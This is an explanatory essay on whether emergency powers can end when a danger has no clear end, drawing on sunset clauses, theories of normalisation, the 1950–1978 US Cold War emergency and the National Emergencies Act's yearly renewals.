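# Emergency powers for dangers that have no clear end

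## Why emergency powers are supposed to end

An emergency power is authority that a government may use only during an emergency. Common examples are powers to ban public meetings, censor the press, search homes without a warrant and send soldiers onto the streets. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of constitutions contain emergency provisions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 governments did so over health concerns during the Covid-19 pandemic.

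The usual defence of emergency powers is that they are temporary, and that when the danger passes, they lapse and ordinary law resumes. This is much easier to picture with a flood or an attempted coup than with terrorism, climate change or the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where there may never be a day when anyone can say the danger is over.

### More power for a limited time

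In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke used "prerogative" to mean an executive's discretion to act for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. The executive holds this discretion until the legislature can conveniently meet and provide for the matter. Its purpose limits it too, since Locke held in chapter 13 that any power people entrust to someone is limited by the purpose they entrust it for.

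The modern version is closer to a bargain, in which the public accepts a more powerful government in exchange for a time limit. In *Emergency's Challenges* (2020), the legal scholar Oren Gross describes emergency powers as a bridge between normal life before a crisis and normal life after it. Alan Greene, another legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *From the War on Terror to Climate Change* (2022) that states in an emergency give up some of the human rights, democracy and rule of law that define them, and that their moral excuse is that these will be restored.

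Abraham Lincoln defended temporary emergency powers in 1863, after suspending habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) during the American Civil War. Critics feared that Americans would lose their liberties for good. Lincoln replied that a man who takes emetics during an illness does not go on craving them once he is well. In *The Ethics of Emergency*, Michael Ignatieff compares this claim with what happened next. Habeas corpus did return after the war, and in 1866 the Supreme Court condemned the suspension. But the precedent outlasted it. In 1942 Franklin Roosevelt's government cited Lincoln's military commissions to justify one of its own, for German saboteurs, and George W. Bush's administration drew on the same precedent after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lincoln's comparison also assumes that the illness ends, so it is a poor guide to emergencies that may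 not.

### Declared emergencies and piecemeal laws

A declared emergency is a formal legal finding that an emergency exists, which makes emergency powers available. It may cover a whole country or only part of it, such as a region where the army is fighting an insurgency. In what Ignatieff calls a selective or piecemeal emergency, the legislature or the executive changes particular rules for particular people without declaring an emergency. His main example is the United States after September 11, which detained some suspects preventively, weakened access to lawyers and widened powers of search and wiretapping.

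Emergency powers are easier to end when they depend on a formal declaration, because revoking the declaration ends them too. With piecemeal laws, some of which carry an expiry date while others are permanent from the start, going back to the old position means finding and repealing them one at a time. Greene adds that a formal declaration has a quarantining effect, because it marks the measures as exceptional. Many states fought Covid-19 without one and stretched their ordinary constitutional rules to fit lockdowns. Greene worries that the stretched rules could serve as a precedent in some later emergency whose existence is easier to dispute than that of a virus.

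### Four ways to end a power

An end condition is whatever is supposed to bring an emergency power to a close. There are four basic kinds.

| End condition | What ends the power | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The calendar | The power to close ports lapses on 30 June. |
| Event | Something that happens in the world | The power to ration fuel lapses when the pipeline reopens. |
| Measured level | A reading that crosses a threshold | The ban on watering crops lapses once the reservoir has stood above 60 percent for 30 days. |
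| Decision | The judgement of a named body | The curfew lapses when parliament votes to end it. |

Emergency powers can end on a fixed date however the danger develops. Tying their end to an event works only if the danger finishes at a definite moment. Tying it to a measured level requires a number that people trust and that officials cannot quietly redefine. Leaving it to a decision can work for any danger, but whether the powers end then depends on who decides and what they stand to lose by declaring the emergency over.

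Real laws often combine these. In republican Rome, the Senate could order the consuls to appoint a dictator for six months, and the dictator had to resign sooner if he finished the work. The most common modern combination is the sunset clause, which makes a law or power expire on a set date unless it is renewed. The renewal can be a notice from the executive or a vote of the legislature. Under a rule of affirmative approval, the power lapses unless the legislature votes to keep it. Under the opposite rule, it continues unless the legislature votes to stop it. This is a much weaker check because legislatures find it easiest to do nothing. US law makes a declared emergency expire every year unless the president renews it. Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that each extension should need a larger majority than the last.

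In practice, a sunset clause sets a date for deciding whether to renew a power, and that decision rests on two assumptions. One is that somebody can tell, when the date arrives, whether the danger has passed. Suppose a parliament passed a detention law after a bombing and there has been no bombing since. The lack of attacks doesn't show whether the law is working, the bombers have given up, or they are preparing another attack. The people best placed to tell usually work for the executive that wants to keep the power.

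The other assumption is that refusing renewal is politically possible. Even when everyone involved is sincere, legislators have a stronger incentive to renew, because one who lets a power lapse a month before an attack may never hold office again, while renewing an unnecessary power does a legislator almost no political harm.

People who study sunset clauses disagree about how useful they are, given these problems. In *Sunset clauses*, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British organisation, defends them as a simple and effective guard against emergency measures becoming normal, but concedes that governments can extend the measures repeatedly. Both the foundation and Molloy (2021), in *Approach with Caution*, say the clauses' value depends on the quality of the review before renewal. Berman (2013) is far more critical. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* argues that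 sunset clauses have made counter-terrorism law in the United States worse, because doubtful legislators vote for a harsh statute on the grounds that it will expire, and then fail to correct it when the expiry date comes. If that is right, the clauses help to entrench the laws they were supposed to limit.

### The way in and the way out

Constitution-writers have generally taken more care over how emergencies start than how they end. In *Permanent Emergency*, a post for a student-edited law journal at Temple University, McCarthy Johnson writes that constitutions set out who may declare an emergency, when and how, but mostly assume that normal government will return by itself. Johnson calls this the exit problem.

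The figures in Bjørnskov and Voigt give this some support. In 2017, 56 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions required a second body to approve the declaration. In a separate dataset, only 35.9 percent of constitutions both limited the emergency to a set period and required the legislature to approve any extension. That second share was a little under 19 percent in 1979, so rules for ending emergencies have improved from a low base. Horváth (2025), in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, sorted 40 European constitutions by how much detail they give. Two had no emergency provisions, eleven made only brief references, and just six belonged to the most detailed group, whose shared features include rules on how long an emergency lasts and on what terms it may continue. Both counts leave out ordinary statutes, so they miss the time limits in France's best-known emergency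 regime, which comes from an act of parliament.

Constitutions also permit emergencies on more grounds than they used to, including some that make an emergency harder to end. The share of emergency constitutions that named a national disaster as a ground rose from 6.9 percent in 1950 to 37.6 percent in 2017, and the share that named "general danger" rose from 16.7 to 25.7 percent. Wars usually end in a ceasefire or a treaty, which gives a wartime emergency a fairly clear end point, but no comparable event marks the end of a general danger.

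Better drafting may not be enough, though. Johnson treats Germany as a partial model of good design. Its constitution provides for several kinds of emergency, each with its own requirements, and gives parliament most of the power to end them. But Israel, which Johnson treats as a case of failure, has exit rules too. The government's emergency regulations expire after three months unless the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, extends them, and the state of emergency itself needs regular renewal. The Knesset could let the state of emergency lapse but has kept renewing it, and it has lasted since 1948.

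### The argument that some emergencies cannot end

These difficulties suggest an argument that temporary authority over certain dangers is impossible in principle:

1. Emergency power is legitimate only if it is temporary.
2. It is temporary only if some recognisable point ends it.
3. Some dangers have no such point.
4. So emergency power over those dangers is either permanent or illegitimate.

The "either" in the conclusion needs explaining, because under step 1 a permanent emergency power is already illegitimate. The sensible reading is that a government facing an endless danger can either stop calling the power an emergency power and defend it as permanent law, or keep promising an end that will not come.

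Step 1 is a moral claim, so historical evidence cannot refute it outright. But counter-terrorism powers that parliaments first passed as temporary and later made permanent give some reason to doubt it, because a power approved by an ordinary vote after open debate may have a claim to legitimacy that an endlessly renewed one lacks. The evidence on step 2 is historical and includes the emergency that the United States declared in 1950, whose powers stayed available until 1978; the yearly renewals of American emergencies since then; and the emergency powers elsewhere that did end. Step 3 depends on the dangers themselves, which here are terrorism after 2001, climate change, and advanced AI. Proposals for advanced AI include a pause, meaning a halt to some or all advanced development that its supporters intend to lift later.

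Most of the dispute is about whether anything can fill the gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is that the power must end at some point, and step 3 is that the danger has no end point. But a power can end on a set date, such as 30 June, however dangerous the world is on 1 July. To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to add that no government will give up a power while the danger lasts. That may well be true, but it is a claim about political behaviour that has to be checked against what governments have done, and it is much weaker than a claim that the power cannot end.

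### How exceptional powers become ordinary

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), written in the aftermath of September 11, gives the best-known reason for thinking that governments will not give up emergency powers. Gross disputes the belief that law can keep emergencies separate from normal times. He argues that exceptional powers become an accepted part of ordinary government, a process called normalisation, and describes several ways this happens.

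The simplest reason for ending emergency powers is that people get used to them. Officials who have worked with fewer restraints do not want the restraints back, and the public stops noticing that they are missing. A 1948 law allowed Israeli governments to issue emergency regulations, and until the early 1970s they did so rarely and mostly for security reasons. After the 1973 war they began to use them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Gross cites a study which found that officials had come to rely on compulsory work orders in strikes where there was no special urgency, because issuing an order was less trouble than negotiating.

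Emergency measures also grow stronger from one crisis to the next. In the first crisis, people judge a new power against ordinary law, and it looks drastic. In the next, they judge against what the government did last time, so the old measure seems mild and something stronger seems necessary. Measures that people once found intolerable can become acceptable. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that Jewish leaders there denounced as the work of a police state. Israel kept the regulations after independence. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. His government later reformed the rules on detention but maintained that a state under siege could not do without special measures, and most of the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote.

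Judges often apply the same constitutional rules to terrorist suspects and burglars, so a ruling that defers to the government in a terrorism case can become a precedent in everyday criminal law. Governments also create agencies and shift authority to the executive to manage a crisis, and these changes remain after it ends. Gross points to the growth of the British cabinet's power during and after the First World War and to the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had approved just before the article went to print.

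An emergency measure can spread without being renewed, as limits on the right to silence did in the United Kingdom. In August 1988 a bomb in County Tyrone, Northern Ireland, killed eight British soldiers. The government's response included a rule that let courts hold a suspect's silence against them. Ministers presented it as a measure against terrorism, but the order Parliament approved was ordinary criminal legislation that applied to every suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament enacted nearly identical rules for England and Wales. Opposition was stronger, but people who had accepted the change in Northern Ireland found it hard to argue that it was outrageous in England and Wales.

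The 1988 order had no end condition, so it is an example of piecemeal lawmaking and not evidence that sunset clauses fail. People in Britain had also argued since the early 1970s that professional criminals abused the right to silence, so terrorism may have been the occasion for a change that some already wanted. Gross's article makes a strong case that normalisation happens, and by what routes. But it collects cases in which powers lasted and does not count those in which they lapsed, so it cannot show how common normalisation is.

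It also implies that a clear end to the danger does not guarantee an end to the power. Habit, precedent and institutional inertia can all operate after a danger has plainly finished, so emergency powers may become permanent even where step 3 of the numbered argument is false. By 2020 Gross was describing sunset clauses and renewal requirements as "mere bumps" on the road to normalisation. The earlier article proposed a radical remedy, in which officials facing the gravest cases would break the law openly, admit it, and leave the public to ratify or condemn what they did, so that the legal system never has to absorb the exception. This avoids the problem of expiry by never granting a legal power, but it suits a single desperate act much better than a policy that has to run for years.

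### Whether a permanent emergency is an emergency at all

Greene objects to a different part of the argument. In *Permanent states of emergency and the rule of law* (2018), he calls the phrase "permanent emergency" an oxymoron, because an emergency is an exception to normal conditions, and something that never stops is a normal condition, even if it is unpleasant. The traditional model also assumes urgency. Ackerman's paradigm case for emergency powers is an imminent threat to the existence of the state, and a threat is unlikely to stay imminent for forty years.

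Step 3 assumes that some dangers, such as terrorism, are endless by nature and so call for permanent powers. Greene replies that the nature of a threat depends largely on the judgement of whoever declares it, and that courts should examine that judgement closely and treat temporariness as a question of law. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, whom Emre Turkut quotes in Verfassungsblog's *On 9/11 and three natures of a permanent state of emergency* (2022), similarly observed that the only new thing about the war on terror was how many people claimed that the emergency had no foreseeable end.

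Greene's comparison of four recent emergencies gives the objection some support. Counter-terrorism powers enacted after September 11 became permanent, and within about a month of the attacks Vice President Dick Cheney was speaking of a "new normalcy". Emergency powers against Covid-19 proved much more likely to lapse, and some governments lifted restrictions before it was safe. Greene offers several reasons for the contrast, of which only the first has much to do with the danger itself. It is easier to prove that a virus exists and to model its spread than to do either for a clandestine group. Officials also came to see terrorism as something to manage rather than defeat. Finally, lockdowns affected everybody, whereas counter-terrorism powers mainly affect a suspect minority, so a majority of voters had their own reasons for wanting lockdowns to end.

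The objection is weaker when the danger persists regardless of what it is called. Greene accepts that threats have an objective side, and that the changes climate change requires are permanent and transformative, whereas emergency measures are supposed to be temporary and defensive. A government would still need to act on such a danger if it were not labelled an emergency. But if it wanted a power for decades, it would bear the burden of justifying that power as ordinary law, under full constitutional standards rather than the looser ones allowed for powers that are promised to expire soon.

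## The Cold War emergency in the United States, 1950 to 1978

In December 1950 President Harry Truman declared a national emergency whose powers stayed available for almost 28 years. American troops had been fighting in Korea since the summer, and China had entered the war against them in November. Congress ended the powers in September 1978, thirteen years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The case therefore bears on the claim that no government will give up a power while the danger behind it lasts.

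### Two proclamations

In Proclamation 2914, signed on 16 December 1950, Truman described the threat as "world conquest by communist imperialism". He called for the country to strengthen its defences as fast as possible so that it could repel any threat and help the United Nations bring lasting peace. He set no date, event or measured level of danger at which the emergency would end. The closest he came to an end condition was lasting peace, which no official could ever certify.

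An armistice in Korea would not have been enough to end the emergency. The night before he proclaimed it, in *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the National Emergency* (1950), Truman blamed the danger on the rulers of the Soviet Union and said it threatened Europe as much as Asia. The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but the emergency continued. The Truman Library Institute's *Harry Truman's National Emergency* (2019) describes it as "limited", but Truman did not use that word in the proclamation or include any limit.

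Sixteen months after declaring this emergency, Truman ended two earlier ones. Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed the first in September 1939 to protect American neutrality, and a broader one in May 1941 to prepare for attacks on the Western Hemisphere. The peace treaty with Japan came into force on 28 April 1952, ending the last of the country's Second World War states of war. That day, in Proclamation 2974, Truman declared that both of Roosevelt's emergencies had ended when the treaty took effect. He added that the proclamation did not affect the 1950 emergency, and repeated the phrase about world conquest.

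The treaty gave Truman an obvious occasion to end the older emergencies. He could expect no such occasion for the newer one, partly because Congress had never declared war over Korea or against the Soviet Union, so there was no formal state of war for a treaty to end.

Even the wartime emergencies ended less neatly than this suggests. Japan had surrendered in September 1945, so they lasted more than six years after the fighting ended. Two weeks before the treaty took effect, Congress also passed a law that kept the 1939 emergency in force solely so that the government could keep using property it held under a 1940 act. A clear end to the danger makes it hard to argue that the emergency continues, but someone still has to end the emergency formally, and may keep part of it in force.

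### What the declaration switched on

In American law, declaring an emergency activates emergency statutes that Congress has already passed. Truman's 1950 proclamation cited none of these statutes, so it made all of them available at once.

Truman's proclamation of a national emergency had limited effect at first. The New York Times reporter Anthony Leviero, in *President Proclaims a National Emergency*, wrote that it revived scores of dormant powers, most of them nominal or tied to particular government-built facilities. The more important ones let the government take back airfields and factories from the Second World War. Truman already had the most critical mobilisation powers under the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in September 1950.

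He used that act on the day of the proclamation to put Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge of a new Office of Defense Mobilization. According to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the new agency had general authority over production, procurement and manpower. Another agency cancelled price increases that Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had just announced. Truman also planned to expand the armed forces from about 2.5 million people to nearly 3.5 million. Much of what Americans noticed about the emergency that winter therefore came from other laws. The declaration's main legal effects came later, as presidents found uses for statutes that it kept in force.

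### The limit the Supreme Court set

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. He cited the emergency of 1950 but no statute that authorised the seizure. His lawyers argued that the Constitution gave the president enough power to act in a crisis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him that June, six to three.

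Justice Hugo Black held that a president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that this order came from neither. Justice Robert Jackson agreed in a separate opinion that became more influential. He described three levels of presidential power:

1. The president is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, because he then has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate.
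2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he has only his own independent powers.
3. He is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he then has his own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter.

Jackson also objected to an emergency power that rests on necessity alone. "Such power either has no beginning or it has no end," he wrote. A court can at least read a statute to find out when the power starts and stops.

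The decision meant that a president could not use a declared emergency to create powers that Congress had withheld. But the Court did not rule on whether the 1950 emergency was still genuine or how long it could last, and the justices accepted that Congress could grant large powers for emergencies. Jackson thought Congress had granted such powers easily and safely, and that the public could read the statutes and learn their limits. He mentioned that the attorney general had listed 99 such powers in 1939, but twenty years after the ruling, no one in the government had a complete list.

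### The Trading with the Enemy Act

The most heavily used of these statutes was the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress passed it in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024), a history that Casey, Rennack and Elsea wrote for the Congressional Research Service. Congress ended many First World War powers in 1921 but kept this act because the government still held a large amount of property it had taken from foreign owners.

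In March 1933 Roosevelt used the act to close the country's banks for four days. The legal basis was weak because the country was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic. Three days later Congress approved what he had done and amended the act. Section 5(b) had been a wartime power over foreign exchange and similar dealings, but it now also applied "during any other period of national emergency declared by the President".

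Under this wording, a president could use section 5(b) during any declared emergency, without showing that the emergency was connected to what he wanted to regulate. Congress set no time limit, so presidents could use the section for new problems as long as one declaration stayed in force.

Presidents first used the 1950 emergency in ways that fitted its stated purpose. Truman relied on it for sanctions against China and North Korea, and his successors for sanctions against Cuba, Vietnam and Cambodia. The connection then became looser. An emergency declared over a Chinese offensive in Korea was a strange basis for Lyndon Johnson's 1968 limits on how much American companies could invest abroad. Britain had devalued the pound, and Johnson wanted to stop so much money from leaving the United States.

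Presidents also invoked the same statute under other emergency declarations. Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy used Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 to maintain controls on gold. Richard Nixon declared a new emergency in 1971 to put a 10 percent surcharge on imports. He avoided naming the Trading with the Enemy Act in that proclamation because the surcharge fell mainly on allies. When an importer sued, the government's lawyers argued that the act had authorized the surcharge anyway, and the appeals court agreed. Nixon and Gerald Ford also used section 5(b) to fill gaps that Congress had left in ordinary legislation, keeping export controls in place when the law behind them expired.

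### The committee that counted the powers

The Vietnam War led senators to look for a way to end the emergency. Presidents had sent Americans to fight there without a declaration of war, and in 1970 Nixon sent troops into Cambodia as well. In 1971 Charles Mathias, a Republican from Maryland, proposed a study of what would happen if the 1950 emergency ended. That was the only emergency anyone in the Senate knew was in force. Mathias and Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, became co-chairs of a special committee, which started work in January 1973.

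The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency soon found that four national emergencies were still in effect, and its staff described them in *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (October 1973). They were the banking emergency of 1933, Truman's emergency, and two that Nixon had declared, one in 1970 over a postal strike and another in 1971 over the currency crisis.

Finding out what powers these declarations gave the president was harder. Neither the executive nor the legislative branch had a complete catalogue, and compiling one by hand would have meant reading 86 volumes of statutes. The Air Force had the United States Code on computer tape at a base in Colorado, so the staff searched it for terms such as "national emergency", "invasion" and "insurrection". The search returned several thousand results, and two teams removed the trivial ones. Together, the remaining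 470 provisions allowed the president to seize property, control transport and communications, restrict travel, send forces abroad and institute martial law.

Congress had granted presidents these powers through normal legislation, often in a rush, and the committee did not accuse presidents of seizing them. In 1933 the two chambers debated the emergency economic laws for eight hours in total, with one copy of the bill on the floor. Few of the legislators who passed emergency laws expected the emergencies to last, so they rarely included a way to end them. At least one restriction, on foreign sales by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was set to expire six months after the Korean emergency ended, but it was still in force in 1976.

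The staff thought Truman's emergency had continued after the Korean War mainly because of the Cold War atmosphere. For years people had accepted the threat of imminent hostilities as a fact of daily life, which made emergency "the normal state of affairs". This is close to what Gross calls normalisation, though the committee was describing a habit of mind that had already begun to weaken.

The committee's statement that most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency rule needs some qualification, because the same paper reports that hundreds of the powers had gone unused. The statement suggests a country governed by decree, but emergency law in the early 1970s mostly meant sanctions, currency rules, procurement and military personnel. The danger lay in how much a president could have done by signing an order, which almost no one knew at the time.

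### How Congress ended it

The committee concluded that an emergency no longer existed. It cited détente (the easing of relations with the Soviet Union and China), twenty years of stable truce in Korea, and the end of American involvement in Indochina. Its standard was that the government no longer needed to operate under emergency conditions, which is much easier to meet than lasting peace. The committee did not argue that the Soviet Union had stopped being dangerous.

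Domestic politics helped end the emergency at least as much as détente did. By the mid-1970s, Watergate and revelations of domestic spying had made Congress eager to restrain presidents of either party. The executive branch put up little resistance. Successive attorneys general cooperated with the committee, and when the bill reached Ford, the Defense, State and Treasury departments told him they had no objection.

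The remaining delays had little to do with national security. The Senate passed a first version without dissent in October 1974, but it died in the House, where the Judiciary Committee had been busy with Nixon's impeachment. The House passed a new version by 388 votes to 5 in September 1975. That version then stalled in the Senate while the responsible committee dealt with reforms to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Ford signed the bill on 14 September 1976. The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) terminated all powers that officials held because of an existing declaration, effective two years later. It also set rules for future emergencies, including yearly expiry.

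The two-year delay shows how far the government had come to depend on the old declarations. The original bill allowed nine months. The Senate extended this to twelve, and the House Judiciary Committee to two years, so that agencies could ask Congress for permanent laws to replace the emergency ones. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), as the committee was by then called, admitted that it had originally planned no exemptions but accepted some after learning that many departments used emergency laws in their daily operations. It urged Congress to refuse requests for permanent powers that were merely convenient.

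### What survived

Instead of repealing every emergency statute, Congress kept most of them on the books and required a new declaration before a president could use them. It made different arrangements for the powers that agencies were actively using.

| Power | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for defying orders in military zones, which the government had used to intern Japanese Americans | Repealed them in 1976 |
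| Most other emergency statutes | Put them out of reach from 14 September 1978 until a president declared a new emergency |
| Awarding military contracts without advertising for bids | Exempted it from the 1976 act |
| Suspending mandatory retirement for military officers | Exempted it from the 1976 act |
| Peacetime economic controls under the Trading with the Enemy Act | Exempted them in 1976, then in 1977 restricted the act to wartime but kept existing country sanctions |
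| Export controls that had relied on the same act | Moved them into ordinary export law in 1977 |

The White House papers on the bill, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's file *9/14/76 HR3884 National Emergencies Act* (1976), show what some of the exemptions were for. Officials had been using the emergency contracting power to direct work to small businesses, disaster areas and places with high unemployment. The retirement power allowed the armed forces to keep some of the 913 service members missing in Southeast Asia on active duty until they returned or their fate was known. None of these reasonable measures depended on a threat of communist world conquest, and Congress could have authorised them directly at any time.

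Sanctions and monetary policy relied too heavily on the Trading with the Enemy Act for Congress to deal with it in the same bill. In 1977 Congress passed a separate law that gave presidents a narrower set of economic powers for future emergencies. It also let them continue any controls on a particular country that they were using under the old act on 1 July 1977. The countries under such controls included Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. To keep the controls on a country in place, the president had to determine each year that they were in the national interest.

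Cuba is now the only country subject to restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act, according to *Cuba condena prórroga de sanciones de EEUU hasta septiembre de 2027* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. On 20 August 2026 Donald Trump signed the latest extension, which runs until 14 September 2027. The Federal Register published it as *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2026). It is a few sentences long and describes no danger, because the 1977 law does not require it to. Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, objected that the renewal was not a minor administrative act.

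Part of the present embargo on Cuba traces legally to a declaration that Truman made during the Korean War, nearly 76 years ago. Presidents renew the authority for it each year, but Congress also wrote the embargo into statute in 1996. If a president let the yearly authority lapse, that separate law would still require most of the restrictions.

### Whether the power ended or moved

In 1978, an emergency power arguably ended while the danger was still there. The Soviet Union had only recently tested its first atomic bomb in 1950, and by 1978 it had thousands of nuclear warheads. If Soviet strength and intentions justified the original declaration, that justification remained. Détente collapsed after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, but no president revived the 1950 emergency. In the 1980s Congress funded Ronald Reagan's large military build-up through normal appropriations.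 This suggests that the country did not need a general state of emergency to contain the Soviet Union, and perhaps had not needed one for a long time.

On the other reading, the emergency could end because everything important in it had already moved into permanent law. The exemptions and the Cuba sanctions support this, as do the institutions the United States built at the start of the Cold War. The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA, the National Security Council and a unified military establishment, which became the Department of Defense in 1949. Congress brought back the draft in 1948. In April 1950 a government policy paper, NSC 68, recommended massive rearmament for a long contest with the Soviet Union. Ending Truman's declaration left this whole structure in place.

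In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a much darker version of such a transformation, a possible future in which specialists in violence, such as soldiers and police, become the most powerful group in society. Air power exposes civilians to the same dangers as soldiers, so the rulers can justify organising everyone for war. They keep the public afraid, direct its labour and leave elections with little meaning. Lasswell meant this as a possibility to watch for and prevent rather than a firm prediction. If it describes the Cold War United States, the repeal of a few old declarations in 1978 made little difference.

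Aaron Friedberg, a scholar of Cold War strategy, argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that the United States avoided becoming a garrison state. Americans distrusted central government, and the Constitution gave opponents of a stronger state many opportunities to block it. Congress rejected universal military training, private companies built most of the weapons, and the federal government never imposed a central plan on industry. The wider record supports his argument. Price controls ended in 1953 and the draft in 1973, and defence spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to under 5 percent in 1978. The historian Michael Hogan gives a less triumphant account in *A Cross of Iron* (1998), which describes the national security state as a compromise between new ideas about security and an older suspicion of standing armies, debt and concentrated power.

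Friedberg's evidence is strong against Lasswell's full picture. It is weaker against the more modest complaint that the Cold War left the country with a large permanent security apparatus, which is clearly true. But that apparatus is poor evidence that emergency powers tend to become permanent. Congress created its main institutions, including the CIA, by ordinary legislation between 1947 and 1949, before Truman declared the emergency, and never promised that they would be temporary.

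A smaller group of powers did move from emergency law into permanent law, mainly sanctions, export controls and some administrative conveniences. The second reading is right for these powers, and the first is right for the hundreds of dormant ones, which presidents could no longer use without a new declaration. So the Cold War case refutes the claim that governments never give up emergency powers during a continuing danger. But it is weaker evidence than a vote of 388 to 5 might suggest, because most of the powers Congress took away in 1978 were not being used, and Congress had given the agencies two years to ask for the rest.

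## The US National Emergencies Act and its yearly expiry

Congress set the rules in the National Emergencies Act, including yearly expiry, to prevent another emergency as long as Truman's. By June 2026, six emergencies declared under those rules had lasted longer than his.

### What the act requires

The U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, contains the act's rules as they now stand. As Congress passed them in 1976, they worked like this:

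1. The president declares a national emergency. The act does not define the term or ask for evidence.
2. The president names the statutes that he or his officials will use. Until then, nobody can use any emergency power, which rules out a blanket declaration like Truman's.
3. The president reports to Congress every six months on what the emergency has cost.
4. Each house of Congress meets at least every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
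5. The emergency ends on its anniversary, unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the 90 days beforehand and sends it to Congress.
6. Congress can end the emergency at any time by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

The House added the yearly expiry late, by amendment during the floor debate in September 1975, according to Relyea's *National Emergency Powers* (2005). *One Emergency After Another* (2026), by the lawyer Ben Diamond, points out that the main check was supposed to be the majority vote in Congress. One supporter, Romano Mazzoli of Kentucky, told the House that the six-monthly reviews would force Congress to face up to each emergency and take the blame as well as the glory.

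### How Congress lost its vote

In 1983, the Supreme Court took away Congress's power to end an emergency by majority vote alone, in a case about immigration. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but the House of Representatives overruled the judge under a law that allowed either house to do so. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. It is therefore unconstitutional for such a resolution to take effect without going to the president, a device known as a legislative veto.

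The National Emergencies Act also relied on a legislative veto, which required both houses rather than one but still bypassed the president. In 1985 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can now keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the Senate committee behind the 1976 act, sponsored the change. He argued that it made little practical difference, because if Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president did not, they would reach an impasse either way. He was wrong about the original act, which let Congress end an emergency over the president's objection.

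In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to help pay for a wall. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the original 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both houses passed a second resolution in September, which Trump also vetoed. Joe Biden ended the emergency when he took office in January 2021, and Trump declared it again on the day he returned to the White House.

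As of February 2025, Congress had never ended an emergency that the president was determined to keep. Members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, but only one became law. President Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the Covid-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to.

The six-monthly reviews had faded long before this. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the Iran emergency twice and decided both times that it should continue. Its chairman was Frank Church, the other co-chair of the committee behind the act. The research service found no record of another review until 2005, when a House member tried to end an emergency over Hurricane Katrina and George W. Bush revoked the emergency before the House could vote. Both houses now treat the review as an opportunity to vote if a member introduces a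 resolution. The House majority can remove that opportunity, as it did in 2021 when it stopped the act's fast-track procedure from applying to resolutions on Covid-19.

### Why sanctions need an emergency

Presidents have declared most national emergencies in order to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that replaced the peacetime use of the Trading with the Enemy Act. To use it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The president can then block or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

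In practice, presidents declare these emergencies to impose sanctions. A president who wants to freeze a foreign general's bank account under IEEPA must first declare an emergency, then renew it every year to keep the account frozen. The law thus gives presidents a reason to prolong emergencies even when nothing urgent is happening.

### Ninety-one declarations

*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running table kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. All but a handful used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). At least 47 emergencies were in force on that date. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old, including 12 that were more than twenty. The table shows neither a renewal nor an ending for six other declarations.

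The number of national emergencies in force has been rising because presidents have declared new ones faster than they have ended old ones. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported 30 in February 2019, and Little (2025) put the figure at around 40 in January 2025.

The remaining 38 have ended. Presidents revoked 32 of them, Congress ended one, and five expired because no president renewed them. Four of those five lapsed on their first anniversary: a second Iran emergency from 1980, the 2009 flu pandemic, and two from 2020, one about foreign equipment in the power grid and one about the supply of critical minerals. The fifth, about uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, was the only one to expire after being renewed, and Barack Obama had declared a new emergency covering the same property a year before it expired.

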